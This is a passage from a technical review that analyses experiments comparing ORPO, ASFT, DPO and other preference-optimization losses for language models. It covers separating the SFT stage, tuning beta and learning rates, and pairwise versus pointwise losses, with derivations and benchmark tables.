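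## ORPO and ASFT with and without a separate supervised stage

In their first experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues tested what a separate SFT stage contributes by training Llama 3.1 8B with ORPO and ASFT, with and without that stage, using only UltraFeedback. With ORPO's original one-stage loss, the model reached an LC win rate of 14.8%. When they ran SFT first and then trained on ORPO's preference term alone, it reached 24.1%, about level with DPO. But the second run both added an SFT stage and removed the SFT term from preference training, and the experiment did not include a run that would separate the effects of these two changes.

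### What the preference terms already contain

Gorbatovski and colleagues used algebra to rewrite the preference terms of ORPO and ASFT so that the SFT loss appears in each, which gave them the idea of splitting the stages. They reasoned that if the preference term already has some of the effect of SFT, a model that has had SFT may not need the extra SFT term.

For ASFT the derivation is short. The sigmoid of an answer's log-odds is its average token probability m, because

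σ( log( m / (1 − m) ) ) = 1 / ( 1 + (1 − m) / m ) = m.

ASFT's preference term therefore reduces, as noted earlier, to −log m(c) − log( 1 − m(r) ). Adding the SFT term gives

ASFT loss = −(1 + λ) × log m(c) − λ × log( 1 − m(r) ).

ASFT is SFT with a heavier weight, plus a penalty on the rejected answer. A penalty of the form −log(1 − m) is known as an unlikelihood term. Hong and colleagues cite the earlier success of such terms in reducing repetitive text as part of their motivation for ORPO.

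ORPO takes the sigmoid of the difference between two log-odds, which equals odds(c) / ( odds(c) + odds(r) ). Multiplying the top and bottom of this fraction by (1 − m(c)) × (1 − m(r)) turns it into

m(c) × (1 − m(r)) / S, with S = m(c) × (1 − m(r)) + m(r) × (1 − m(c)).

Taking the negative logarithm gives

ORPO preference term = −log m(c) − log( 1 − m(r) ) + log S.

The full losses of the two methods therefore differ only by λ × log S. Since 1 − S equals m(c) × m(r) + (1 − m(c)) × (1 − m(r)), which can't be negative, S is at most 1 and ORPO's loss is never larger than ASFT's. (The published proof assumes that m(c) and m(r) add up to at most 1. Average token probabilities can break that assumption, but the result holds without it.)

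In the formula, log S may cancel −log m(c), so the presence of −log m(c) doesn't prove that ORPO's preference term can replace SFT. For example, when m(c) = 0.5 and m(r) = 0.4, −log m(c) is 0.693 and log S is −0.693. The gradients are more informative, so the table below compares them at m(c) = 0.5. It shows how strongly each loss pushes down the rejected answer's average log-probability, as a percentage of how strongly it pushes up the chosen answer's.

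| Loss | m(r) = 0.4 | m(r) = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO, joint loss, λ = 0.1 | 6% | 3% |
| ORPO, joint loss, λ = 1 | 37% | 22% |
| ORPO, preference term only | 83% | 67% |
| ASFT, joint loss, λ = 0.1 | 6% | 3% |
| ASFT, joint loss, λ = 1 | 33% | 17% |
| ASFT, preference term only | 67% | 33% |

Removing the SFT term changes ORPO more than ASFT. ORPO no longer mainly imitates the chosen answers. Instead, it pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down about equally hard, much as DPO does, and both pushes fade once the model separates the pair well. ASFT's preference term always pushes the chosen answer up at the full strength of SFT, while its push on the rejected answer fades as that answer becomes unlikely. Late in training, ASFT is therefore close to plain SFT even without the SFT term, so one would expect it to gain less than ORPO from splitting the stages.

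### The runs and their scores

For the one-stage runs, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the base model on each method's joint loss (the SFT term plus the preference term). They searched over learning rates of 6 × 10⁻⁶, 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 1 × 10⁻⁵; λ values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0; and one or two epochs.

The two-stage runs began with one epoch of SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen answers, at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶. One epoch of preference training followed, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, 7 × 10⁻⁷ or 1 × 10⁻⁶. Some ORPO and ASFT runs used the preference term alone, and others used the joint loss.

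| Start | Training | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SFT | 6.7 (0.43) | 4.5 (0.63) | 3.5 |
| Base | ORPO, joint loss | 14.8 (0.71) | 10.3 (0.95) | 8.4 |
| Base | ASFT, joint loss | 14.5 (0.73) | 10.2 (0.94) | 7.5 |
| SFT | ORPO, joint loss | 13.4 (0.69) | 9.3 (0.91) | 7.7 |
| SFT | ASFT, joint loss | 11.4 (0.63) | 7.5 (0.83) | 7.5 |
| SFT | ORPO, preference term only | 24.1 (0.84) | 17.8 (1.17) | 15.3 |
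| SFT | ASFT, preference term only | 16.4 (0.72) | 11.9 (0.99) | 10.6 |
| SFT | DPO | 23.4 (0.85) | 20.0 (1.18) | 17.5 |

DPO leads one-stage ORPO by 8.6 points on LC win rate, nearly eight standard errors, and by 9.1 points on Arena-Hard. Every model in the table was trained on the same 61,135 pairs, so extra demonstrations can't explain this gap, though they might explain the gaps for Zephyr and the SimPO paper's Mistral base setting.

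The odds ratio doesn't explain one-stage ORPO's low score either. With a separate SFT stage and no SFT term in its loss, ORPO scores 0.7 points above DPO on LC win rate and 2.2 points below it on both raw win rate and Arena-Hard. All three differences are small enough that the choice of prompts could produce them.

The experiment also gives ORPO a better SFT baseline than the original paper did. One-stage ORPO scores 8.1 LC points higher than a model trained with SFT on the same chosen answers, a difference of about ten standard errors, so the penalty on rejected answers probably helps. The baseline still isn't perfect, because SFT ran for one epoch and the one-stage methods did best with two.

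Gorbatovski and colleagues found that λ = 1 worked best for both ORPO and ASFT. This is well above the values in the ORPO paper, where Hong and colleagues argued that a minor penalty is sufficient.

### The missing combination

For each method, a run can start from the base model or an SFT model, and it can use the joint loss or the preference term alone. The experiment covers three of these four combinations.

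| LC win rate | Joint loss | Preference term only |
|---|---|---|
| Base start | ORPO 14.8, ASFT 14.5 | not run |
| SFT start | ORPO 13.4, ASFT 11.4 | ORPO 24.1, ASFT 16.4 |

Starting from the SFT model didn't help when the loss still included the SFT term. ORPO lost 1.4 LC points, which may be chance, and ASFT lost 3.1, which is about three standard errors. On Arena-Hard, ORPO lost 0.7 points and ASFT's score didn't change. Removing the SFT term from these runs then added 10.7 LC points for ORPO and, as the gradients suggest, a smaller 5.0 for ASFT.

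Gorbatovski and colleagues advise developers to include an SFT phase because it consistently improves alignment. Their table supports a narrower claim, that an SFT stage followed by training without an SFT term beats the joint loss. They do note that the joint loss gives poor results even when training starts from an SFT model.

Meng and colleagues saw an effect of similar size with a different method, SimPO, where adding an SFT term lowered the score by 12.3 LC points. Two teams have therefore found that continued imitation after SFT lowers scores on this benchmark. The term also raised SimPO's score on school mathematics, which the split experiment didn't measure, so removing it may have a drawback that doesn't appear in these results.

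For the runs that start from SFT, the paper lists only the learning rates it searched and doesn't give λ for the joint losses. If λ was as low as 0.1, those two runs were almost pure SFT on answers the model had already seen, and a larger λ might have narrowed the 10.7-point difference.

The experiments do not include the base model trained on the preference term alone. If ORPO reached about 24% that way, the SFT stage would be unnecessary and the SFT term would be the only problem. If it scored far lower, ORPO would need both the SFT stage and the removal of the SFT term to reach that score.

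For ORPO, the lower score seems more likely, because its preference term depends only on how the two answers compare, and a base model can satisfy it without learning to write either one. Tunstall and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they ran DPO directly on the Mistral base model, which didn't learn the chat format. Their result is only suggestive, because if they used Zephyr's usual DPO learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the rate alone could have caused the failure.

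ASFT differs because its preference term includes the whole SFT loss. Adam's updates depend little on the overall scale of the loss, so dropping the SFT term is nearly the same as making λ very large. At λ = 1, ASFT gives the chosen answer twice the weight of the rejected one, and without the SFT term it gives them equal weight. The missing ASFT run is therefore not far beyond the settings that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried, and a complete failure would be surprising.

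### Does the data-size experiment fill the gap?

Gorbatovski and colleagues nominally supplied the missing runs in a later experiment on how much SFT data is necessary, where they applied the preference terms of ORPO and ASFT directly to the base model. They report that no method performed as well from the base model as it did after SFT on all of UltraChat.

The runs without SFT used the settings that had worked best after full SFT. For ORPO, these were one epoch at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, whereas the best one-stage ORPO run used two epochs at 1 × 10⁻⁵. With Adam, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps gives a rough limit on how far the parameters can move. This limit was 40 times lower for the ORPO run without SFT than for the best one-stage run, and about 17 times lower for ASFT. A base model can hardly learn to write chat answers with so little movement, whichever loss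 is used.

These runs also had a β inside the preference term, 0.5 for ORPO and 0.1 for ASFT, while the first experiment in effect fixed it at 1. They show that a recipe for the second stage doesn't work on its own, but they don't test the preference term from a base model under suitable settings. Six runs per method would be enough for a first test, repeating the three learning rates and two training lengths of the one-stage search without the SFT term.

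### The edges of the one-stage search

One-stage ORPO did best with the highest learning rate, the largest λ and the most epochs (two) that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried. One-stage ASFT also did best with the largest λ and two epochs, but with the lowest learning rate. Mahadik and colleagues advise extending a search range when the best value is at its edge. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not do this, so both one-stage scores may be too low.

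Gorbatovski and colleagues based their learning rates on similar values suggested in the ORPO and ASFT papers. Their search is therefore a reasonable test of one-stage training as its inventors recommended it, but a weaker test of how well one-stage training can perform at its best.

One-stage ORPO would need to gain more than 9 points from further tuning to match the two-stage version. That is a large gain, but tuning can have effects of about this size. When the same researchers later added a β to ASFT's preference term, the best value raised its LC win rate by 8.27 points. The two-stage scores could have improved too, since the SFT model was trained at only one learning rate and ORPO's β was still fixed at 1. Better tuning of both versions might narrow the gap somewhat, but to close it, the one-stage version would have to gain far more than the two-stage version.

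The two-stage version scored 9.3 points higher with about three quarters of the compute, so compute can't explain the gap. By the earlier rule of thumb, two epochs of one-stage ORPO take 12 units per pair, while an epoch of SFT plus an epoch on ORPO's preference term takes 9.

The learning rate also changes with the number of stages, and this is harder to fix with a wider search. The two-stage version used a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶ for SFT and 1 × 10⁻⁶ or less for preference training. A one-stage run has to do both at the same rate, and the best rate for ORPO was at least ten times higher than any used for preference training after SFT. Part of the benefit of two stages may come from giving each kind of training its own rate. A developer could test this in a single run by lowering the learning rate partway through and raising λ at the same time. Such a run would be hard to classify as one-stage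 or two-stage, since it would have the same order of training as SFT followed by preference training.

Finally, the comparison between starting from the base model and starting from its SFT version covers only one model and doesn't repeat runs with different seeds. Judging by the limited evidence on preference training, the seed is unlikely to explain a difference of 10.7 points. It could easily explain the 1.4-point difference between ORPO's two joint-loss runs.

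### ASFT's claimed insensitivity to the starting model

Wang and colleagues argue in the ASFT paper that their method is not sensitive to the initial model. They base this on the slope of the preference term with respect to each answer's probability, which is −1 / m(c) for the chosen answer and 1 / (1 − m(r)) for the rejected one. As m(c) rises toward 1 and m(r) falls toward 0, both slopes approach 1 in size. Wang and colleagues conclude from this that ASFT treats the two answers in a balanced way wherever training begins.

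However, the balance between the slopes does not carry over to the actual updates. Training changes parameters, and a given parameter change moves a small probability less than a large one, so the push on the rejected answer is proportional to m(r) / (1 − m(r)), which goes to zero as the answer becomes unlikely.

The ASFT paper's experiments could not settle the question, because all of them started from Meta's instruct version of Llama 3 8B. Wang and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback for two epochs at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, with λ = 0.1. On Arena-Hard, the instruct model scored 21.9% before this training. ORPO raised the score to 28.4%, DPO to 31.8% and ASFT to 32.5%. ASFT's lead over DPO is smaller than the usual sampling error on this benchmark. The paper gives only one learning rate for all models. If DPO was trained at that rate too, the rate was ten times the highest that Meng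 and colleagues tried for DPO.

ASFT's 4.1-point lead over ORPO is larger, but the losses are unlikely to have caused it. Wang and colleagues write that λ is typically 0.1 for ORPO too. At that value, for the pair with m(c) = 0.5 and m(r) = 0.4, ASFT pushes the chosen answer up 1.10 times as strongly as plain SFT does, and ORPO 1.08 times as strongly. Both push the rejected answer down equally. Losses this similar should produce similar models unless something else differed between the runs.

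In the experiment by Gorbatovski and colleagues, ASFT doesn't beat ORPO with any combination of starting model and loss. The two score almost the same in one-stage training, but ORPO leads by 7.7 LC points when the loss is the preference term alone. With the joint loss, ASFT's score drops from 14.5% to 11.4% when training starts from an SFT model. This counts against the claim that ASFT is insensitive to the starting model, though the two runs used different learning rates and numbers of epochs.

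Algebraically, a very small β should bring ASFT closer to ORPO, because ASFT's two sigmoids, which both contain β, are then close to one half and the gradient for each pair points in the same direction as ORPO's. This may be why ASFT gained more than ORPO from tuning β, 8.27 points compared with 3.46.

### Does new SFT data explain the opposite result?

Meng and colleagues reported that ORPO did better when it started from an SFT model than from a base model, but in the newer experiment ORPO's joint loss did slightly worse after SFT. The SFT data could explain the difference, since Meng's team used UltraChat, while the newer experiment's SFT stage added no new text.

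The scores don't fit this explanation well. Meng and colleagues' Llama 3 8B model had an LC win rate of 6.2% after SFT on UltraChat, and ORPO raised it to 12.2%. Gorbatovski and colleagues' Llama 3.1 8B model had a win rate of 6.7% after SFT on UltraFeedback, and ORPO's joint loss raised it to 13.4%. The models and evaluations aren't identical, but ORPO reached a similar win rate after either kind of SFT.

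The disagreement more likely comes from the runs that started from a base model. The newer experiment's run reached 14.8%. If Meng's team also tried such a run with Llama 3 8B, it must have scored below 12.2%, perhaps because of the low learning rate discussed earlier.

The newer paper's later experiments also help estimate the value of extra text, because Gorbatovski and colleagues ran SFT on UltraChat instead of UltraFeedback. If we subtract the gains due to tuning β from the final scores, ORPO's preference term with β at 1 has an LC win rate of about 24.8%, compared with 24.1% after SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen answers. More than three times as many SFT examples, all of them new text, therefore made almost no difference. For ASFT, the same subtraction gives about 12.6%, which is lower than the 16.4% after SFT on UltraFeedback. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that access to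 UltraChat explains little of the advantage of two-stage training on AlpacaEval 2.

### How much supervised training the second stage needs

The data-size experiment shows how small the SFT stage can be. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran SFT on seven portions of UltraChat, from 1% to 100%, then trained each resulting model with eight preference methods. The last two columns of this table are estimates based on a batch size of 128 and the rule of thumb for compute.

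| Share of UltraChat | Conversations | SFT steps | SFT compute relative to one epoch of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,079 | 16 | 1% |
| 3% | 6,236 | 49 | 4% |
| 5% | 10,393 | 81 | 6% |
| 10% | 20,786 | 162 | 13% |
| 25% | 51,966 | 406 | 32% |
| 50% | 103,932 | 812 | 64% |
| 100% | 207,865 | 1,624 | 128% |

The final models had nearly the same LC win rates with 10% of UltraChat as with all of it. Gorbatovski and colleagues say in their summary for general readers that 5 to 10% of the data gives most of the benefit. Scores drop sharply below that range, and the researchers note that going from 3% to 5% more than doubles the final score.

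The rise over about 4,000 conversations is so steep that it looks more like a threshold than a gradual gain in knowledge. The model may need a certain amount of training to learn the chat format and when to stop, and preference training may work poorly until it has. The experiment can't separate the amount of data from the amount of training, because a smaller portion also meant fewer steps. Training for several epochs on the 1% portion would show whether 2,079 conversations are enough if they are repeated. The settings for preference training also came from the model with full SFT, which may have disadvantaged the models with less SFT.

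These results weaken the argument that one-stage training takes less compute. SFT on 10% of UltraChat adds about 13% to the compute of one epoch of DPO if all texts are equally long. The true figure is higher because many UltraChat conversations have several turns. Even so, this small SFT stage followed by one epoch on ORPO's preference term would take less than 60% of the compute of two epochs of one-stage ORPO. One-stage training still spares the developer a second run, but it doesn't necessarily require less data, since the first experiment took all its SFT examples from the preference pairs.

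These findings apply to chat benchmarks scored by a judge model. Other abilities may depend more on the SFT stage. In Saeidi and colleagues' runs, doubling the SFT data helped DPO far more on school mathematics than on Arena-Hard.

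## Eight methods tuned on a shared grid of learning rates and β

ORPO and ASFT ran like DPO once they were split into two stages, except that neither had a β to tune. In the second part of their paper, Gorbatovski and colleagues added a β to both and tuned eight preference methods over roughly the same grid of learning rates and β values. For each model, all eight methods started from the same SFT checkpoint. ORPO and ASFT ran without their SFT term, so none of the new scores came from one-stage training. This tests whether the losses still differ once each is properly tuned. On Llama 3.1 8B, DPO, SimPO and ORPO were within 1.5 points of each other on LC win rate, while ASFT was 6 points behind DPO.

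### How β enters ORPO and ASFT

The new β multiplies the log-odds before they go into the sigmoid:

ORPO preference term = −log σ( β × ( log odds(c) − log odds(r) ) )

ASFT preference term = −log σ( β × log odds(c) ) − log σ( −β × log odds(r) )

With β = 1, both terms are the same as before. In ORPO, β only controls how quickly a pair loses influence as the model separates its two answers. Suppose the average token probability is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.25 for the rejected one. At β = 1, this pair has 50% of the weight of a pair whose answers are equally likely, and at β = 0.5 it has 73%. Changing β does not affect the balance between raising the chosen answer's probability and lowering the rejected one's.

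In ASFT, β also changes that balance. The table assumes m(c) = 0.5 and shows how strongly each term pushes down the rejected answer's average log-probability, as a percentage of how strongly it pushes up the chosen answer's.

| m(r) | ASFT, β = 1 | ASFT, β = 0.1 | ORPO, any β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67% | 82% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 63% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 49% | 56% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 39% | 51% |

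At β = 0.1, ASFT keeps penalizing a rejected answer even when that answer is already unlikely, much as ORPO does, so tuning β can improve ASFT more than it can improve ORPO.

Gorbatovski and colleagues measured the gain on two tasks. For the first, GPT-4o compared 500 summaries of Reddit posts by Llama 3.2 3B with reference summaries. For the second, UltraFeedback, they used the length-controlled (LC) win rate of Llama 3.1 8B. The scores at β = 1 below are the tuned scores minus the reported gains.

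| Task | Method | β = 1 | Best β | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, win rate | ORPO | 83.2 | 90.2 | 7.0 |
| Reddit summaries, win rate | ASFT | 43.8 | 87.2 | 43.4 |
| UltraFeedback, LC win rate | ORPO | 24.79 | 28.25 | 3.46 |
| UltraFeedback, LC win rate | ASFT | 12.55 | 20.82 | 8.27 |

On the summaries, ASFT without a tuned β was only 8 points better than the SFT model, which won 35.6% of comparisons. With the best β, ASFT came close to the other seven methods, which all scored between 90% and 93%. A paper that left β at 1 would have reported a large difference between ASFT and DPO on this task, nearly all of it due to β.

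Gorbatovski and colleagues report a larger gain for ORPO, 13.45 points, in the abstract of the May 2025 version of their paper. This is the full difference between one-stage ORPO, at 14.8%, and the tuned two-stage version, at 28.25%, and most of it comes from splitting the stages.

Even ORPO's 3.46-point gain seems to depend on a single run. For each method, the paper reports the mean LC win rate of its three best settings, which is 25.67% for ORPO. If the best is 28.25%, the other two must add up to 48.76. The best run with β = 1 scored about 24.79%, so it must be the second-best run on the grid, and the third scored about 23.97%. So only one of ORPO's settings on Llama 8B did better than leaving β out. ASFT's gain is much more secure, because its three best settings average 20.26%, nearly 8 points above its score at β = 1.

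### Models, data and grid

Four of the eight methods have not come up so far. IPO (identity preference optimization) uses the same log-ratio margin as DPO but pushes it toward a fixed target of 1 / (2β). NCA (noise contrastive alignment), Cal-DPO (calibrated DPO) and APO-Zero (a form of anchored preference optimization) also compare the model with a frozen reference, but raise or lower each answer's log-ratio separately.

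For the chat experiments, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with one epoch of SFT on UltraChat, at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶, followed by preference training on UltraFeedback. For the preference training, they planned a grid of four learning rates, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶, and at least six values of β per method.

They also trained the 7B and 14B versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. This experiment used 78,080 examples for SFT and 52,864 preference pairs. It used no judge model because a program can check the answers in all six test sets.

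### The best settings

Each cell gives the learning rate and then β.

| Model and data | DPO | SimPO | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Reddit | 7 × 10⁻⁷, 0.05 | 3 × 10⁻⁷, 0.5 | 3 × 10⁻⁷, 0.5 | 3 × 10⁻⁷, 0.001 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 7 × 10⁻⁷, 1.0 | 5 × 10⁻⁷, 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.003 | 6 × 10⁻⁷, 1.0 | 5 × 10⁻⁷, 0.5 | 7 × 10⁻⁷, 0.1 |
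| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 3 × 10⁻⁷, 0.005 | 3 × 10⁻⁷, 2.0 | 3 × 10⁻⁷, 0.7 | 5 × 10⁻⁷, 0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | 5 × 10⁻⁷, 0.1 | 3 × 10⁻⁷, 20 | 3 × 10⁻⁷, 0.001 | 3 × 10⁻⁷, 0.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, mathematics | 3 × 10⁻⁷, 0.05 | 3 × 10⁻⁷, 20 | 3 × 10⁻⁷, 0.005 | 7 × 10⁻⁷, 0.5 |

On UltraFeedback, DPO's best β was between 0.003 and 0.01. The usual value of 0.1, which both Zephyr and the ORPO paper's baselines used, is 10 to 33 times higher. With 300-token answers, a pair loses nearly all its influence at β = 0.1 once the average token's probability has changed by about 5%. At β = 0.003, that probability would have to change by a factor of five. One epoch at these learning rates is unlikely to change it that much, so with its best β on Llama 8B, DPO keeps learning from nearly every pair until training ends. The learning rate and number of steps are then the main limits on how far the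 model moves. A fixed β of 0.1 rules out this kind of training.

Giving every method the same β of 0.1 would be no fairer, because on Llama 8B the best β is 0.1 for ASFT, 0.5 for ORPO and 1.0 for SimPO.

However, a β of 0.1 was best for DPO on mathematics with Qwen 7B. The data seems to matter at least as much as the model, because the best β also changed between the two tasks on Llama 3B. It was five times higher on the Reddit summaries than on UltraFeedback for DPO, and 200 times lower for ASFT.

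### Comparing two answers or scoring each alone

Gorbatovski and colleagues sort the methods by the score each method assigns to an answer and by how the loss uses that score. The score may be a log-ratio to the reference model or a log-odds. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' scores, while a pointwise loss has a separate term for each answer.

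The table gives the tuned results. The mathematics column is the average success rate across the six test sets.

| Method | Loss | Llama 3B: LC | Llama 8B: LC | Llama 8B: LC, mean of three best settings | Llama 8B: Arena-Hard | Qwen 14B: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 5.02 | 10.27 | – | 2.6 | 24.0 |
| DPO | pairwise | 11.43 | 26.82 | 26.16 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 11.24 | 28.18 | 27.07 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
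| SimPO | pairwise | 10.56 | 27.65 | 26.99 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 10.67 | 28.25 | 25.67 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 10.36 | 23.15 | 22.52 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | 10.33 | 23.21 | 22.51 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.62 | 23.19 | 22.75 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 10.63 | 20.82 | 20.26 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

On Llama 8B, every pairwise method beats every pointwise one on both benchmarks. The smallest LC gap between the groups, from NCA to DPO, is 3.6 points, or about three standard errors. LC scores within the pairwise group span 1.4 points, which the choice of prompts could easily produce.

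ORPO and ASFT offer the most direct comparison, because both use the log-odds and differ only in whether the loss compares the two answers. They are 7.4 LC points apart. DPO and ORPO both compare the answers but score them differently, and they are 1.4 points apart. So the odds ratio, for which ORPO is named, seems to matter little here. ASFT's separate treatment of the two answers, which Wang and colleagues presented as its advantage over ORPO, looks like a disadvantage.

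The order is the same on Mistral, but the LC scores are closer together. IPO leads with 24.52%, and SimPO scores 23.05%, Cal-DPO 22.48% and NCA 21.47%. The paper reports standard errors of about 0.1 points for these LC scores, compared with about 0.8 for Llama 8B on the same 805 prompts. The raw win rates on Mistral have ordinary errors of about 1.2 to 1.3 points, so such small LC errors are hard to believe, and SimPO's 0.6-point lead over Cal-DPO is best treated as a tie. The groups are further apart on Arena-Hard, where SimPO scores 22.3% and IPO 15.9%, against 12.7% for Cal-DPO and 12.0% for NCA.

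On Llama 3B, all eight LC scores lie within 1.1 points. The means of the three best settings don't separate the groups either, since Cal-DPO and NCA both rank above SimPO and ORPO.

### What the permutation test adds

Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether such a split could arise by chance. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two labeled groups of four. The test computes the difference between the two group means for each division, and the p-value is the share of divisions with a difference at least as large as the one between the pairwise and pointwise methods.

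| Benchmark | Llama 3B: pairwise lead | Llama 3B: p | Llama 8B: pairwise lead | Llama 8B: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, LC win rate | 0.49 | 0.057 | 5.13 | 0.014 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 1.51 | 0.014 | 7.36 | 0.014 |
| Arena-Hard | 1.40 | 0.014 | 4.85 | 0.014 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 0.01 | 0.443 | 0.25 | 0.014 |

The lowest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, and it occurs whenever the four pairwise methods take the top four places, whatever the size of the gaps. This happened on all four measures for Llama 8B and on two of the four for Llama 3B, where the average lead was only about 1.5 points. The leads are therefore much more informative than the p-value about the difference between the two model sizes.

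The test also treats the eight methods as independent draws, but several are closely related. DPO and IPO, for example, use the same margin. The four results for Llama 8B all come from the same eight trained models, so they aren't separate confirmations. The repeat on Mistral counts for more because it uses a different model.

The check on the three best settings tests whether one lucky run per method produced the split between pairwise and pointwise methods. It is most useful for ORPO, whose top score is far above the rest. Even ORPO's third-best setting, at about 24.0%, scores higher than the best setting of any pointwise method. Without ORPO's top run, the pairwise methods still rank above the pointwise ones, but ORPO is no longer first among the pairwise methods.

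Gorbatovski and colleagues also ran mathematics experiments with two scores from other papers, AlphaPO's and f-DPO's (f-DPO is a generalization of DPO). They put each score into both a pairwise and a pointwise loss, so that only the type of comparison changed. With Qwen 14B, the pairwise version led by 2.4 points for AlphaPO's score and 0.9 for f-DPO's. With Qwen 7B, the leads were 0.2 and 0.3 points, about as large as the variation between repeated evaluations.

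### The proposed cause: prompt-specific bias

Some prompts have answers that all score high, and others have answers that all score low. Gorbatovski and colleagues call the average score of a prompt's answers its bias. The model can't learn from this bias which answer is better.

A pairwise loss does not depend on this average, because adding the same amount to both scores leaves their difference unchanged. The gradients on the two scores therefore always sum to zero. For ASFT's preference term with β = 1, the sum is m(c) + m(r) − 1, which is zero only if the two average token probabilities add up to 1. The model can lower the loss by raising both probabilities if they are 0.3 and 0.2, or by reducing both if they are 0.8 and 0.7. Part of the training then goes into shifting the average score of each prompt's answers.

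According to the argument, this wastes some of the model's limited capacity. On an easy task, the model has enough capacity for both jobs, and the two kinds of loss do equally well. On a very hard task, the model lacks the capacity to remove much of the bias anyway. Pointwise losses should therefore fall behind mainly on tasks of medium difficulty, as Gorbatovski and colleagues put it in their summary for general readers.

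To test the idea, they built a small artificial problem. Each of 2,000 examples has one number representing the prompt and two representing the quality of its answers. In the biased version, they added 0.9 to both quality scores for half the prompt range. They then trained networks with one to eight hidden units to pick the better answer, and averaged the results over 1,000 random seeds.

Without the added bias, all losses were equally accurate at every network size. With it, pairwise losses were clearly more accurate at three hidden units, but the results overlapped at one unit and converged again above four. Pointwise training removed more of the bias, as measured by how much scores varied between prompts rather than within them. In the real models, this measure was also lower for pointwise methods on Llama 8B, but results on Llama 3B were mixed.

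This is good evidence that the mechanism can produce such a pattern, but weaker evidence that it did so in the language models. The match between three hidden units and Llama 8B was made after the results were known. Lower bias in the pointwise models also doesn't show that removing the bias made them worse.

The six mathematics test sets differ greatly in difficulty, which allows one more check. The table gives group averages for Qwen 14B on four of them, from easy to very hard.

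| Test set | Pairwise | Pointwise | Difference | Do all pairwise methods beat all pointwise ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.7 | 86.4 | 0.3 | no |
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 50.8 | 3.8 | yes |
| AMC23 | 27.6 | 24.5 | 3.1 | yes |
| AIME24 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | no |

The gap appears on benchmarks with mid-range scores and vanishes where scores are very high or very low, as the hypothesis would suggest. But the hypothesis concerns the difficulty of the training task, and here the same models are tested on every benchmark. Scores near the top or bottom of a scale also leave less room for a difference. The groups overlap on MinervaMath, where success rates are about 20%, and this fits the pattern less well.

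A rival explanation is that pointwise losses keep pushing the model to make the chosen answer more likely, regardless of how likely the rejected one is. Two teams had already found that adding an SFT term to preference training lowers LC win rates, and a pointwise loss applies a milder form of the same pressure. The real-model experiments can't separate this effect from any drop in performance caused by removing bias.

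The difference between pairwise and pointwise losses is also a matter of degree. When training starts, the log-ratios are all zero, and DPO, IPO, NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero all push the chosen answer up and the rejected one down equally hard. The methods diverge only as the log-ratios grow, and they do so more slowly when β is small. Cal-DPO contains DPO's pairwise term, but at its best β on Llama 8B, 0.0003, its two pointwise terms are thousands of times stronger at the start of training.

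Li, Leng and colleagues, in *Reward Alignment Optimization*, argue for a pointwise method on the grounds that DPO's pairwise loss can make even preferred answers less likely. Their method uses a separate reward model to set a target probability for each answer, so it has more information than which of two answers is better. Gorbatovski and colleagues limit their conclusion in favor of pairwise losses to fixed datasets of simple preference pairs, so both positions may be right.

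### How equal the tuning was

The paper's appendix lists several exceptions to the planned grid. The table gives the number of combinations of learning rate and β for the UltraFeedback runs, assuming the researchers tried every combination in the listed ranges.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18 | 24 |
| IPO | 18 | 24 |
| SimPO | 7 | 32, plus a search over γ |
| ORPO | 24 | 44 |
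| APO-Zero | 28 | 24 |
| NCA | 36 | 36 |
| Cal-DPO | 24 | 28 |
| ASFT | 24 | 36 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues tried only one learning rate for SimPO on Llama 8B, 6 × 10⁻⁷, and fixed the ratio of γ to β following Meng and colleagues' recommendation. They did not test DPO and IPO at the lowest learning rate on the Llama models because the scores were already falling as the rate went down. On Mistral, they tried eleven values of β for ORPO and six for DPO. Four of ORPO's extra values lie between 0.5 and 1.0, including the best, 0.7. They did no such fine search around β = 0.005 for DPO.

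These differences in search size don't undermine the finding that pairwise methods performed better. On Llama 8B, the pointwise methods had 112 combinations in total and the pairwise methods had 67, so any advantage from a larger search went to the pointwise methods. The differences matter more for close rankings within a group, such as ORPO against DPO.

The range of learning rates is a more serious limitation. In 15 of the 23 learning-rate searches on UltraFeedback, the best rate was the highest or lowest on the planned grid. On Llama 8B, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest rate, so lower rates might have helped them. DPO and IPO did best at the highest and might have gained from higher ones. The loss may be small, since β can partly make up for a poor learning rate, but a wider grid could move the two groups in either direction. On mathematics, SimPO's best β for both Qwen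 models was 20, the largest value on its grid, so its scores there may also be too low.

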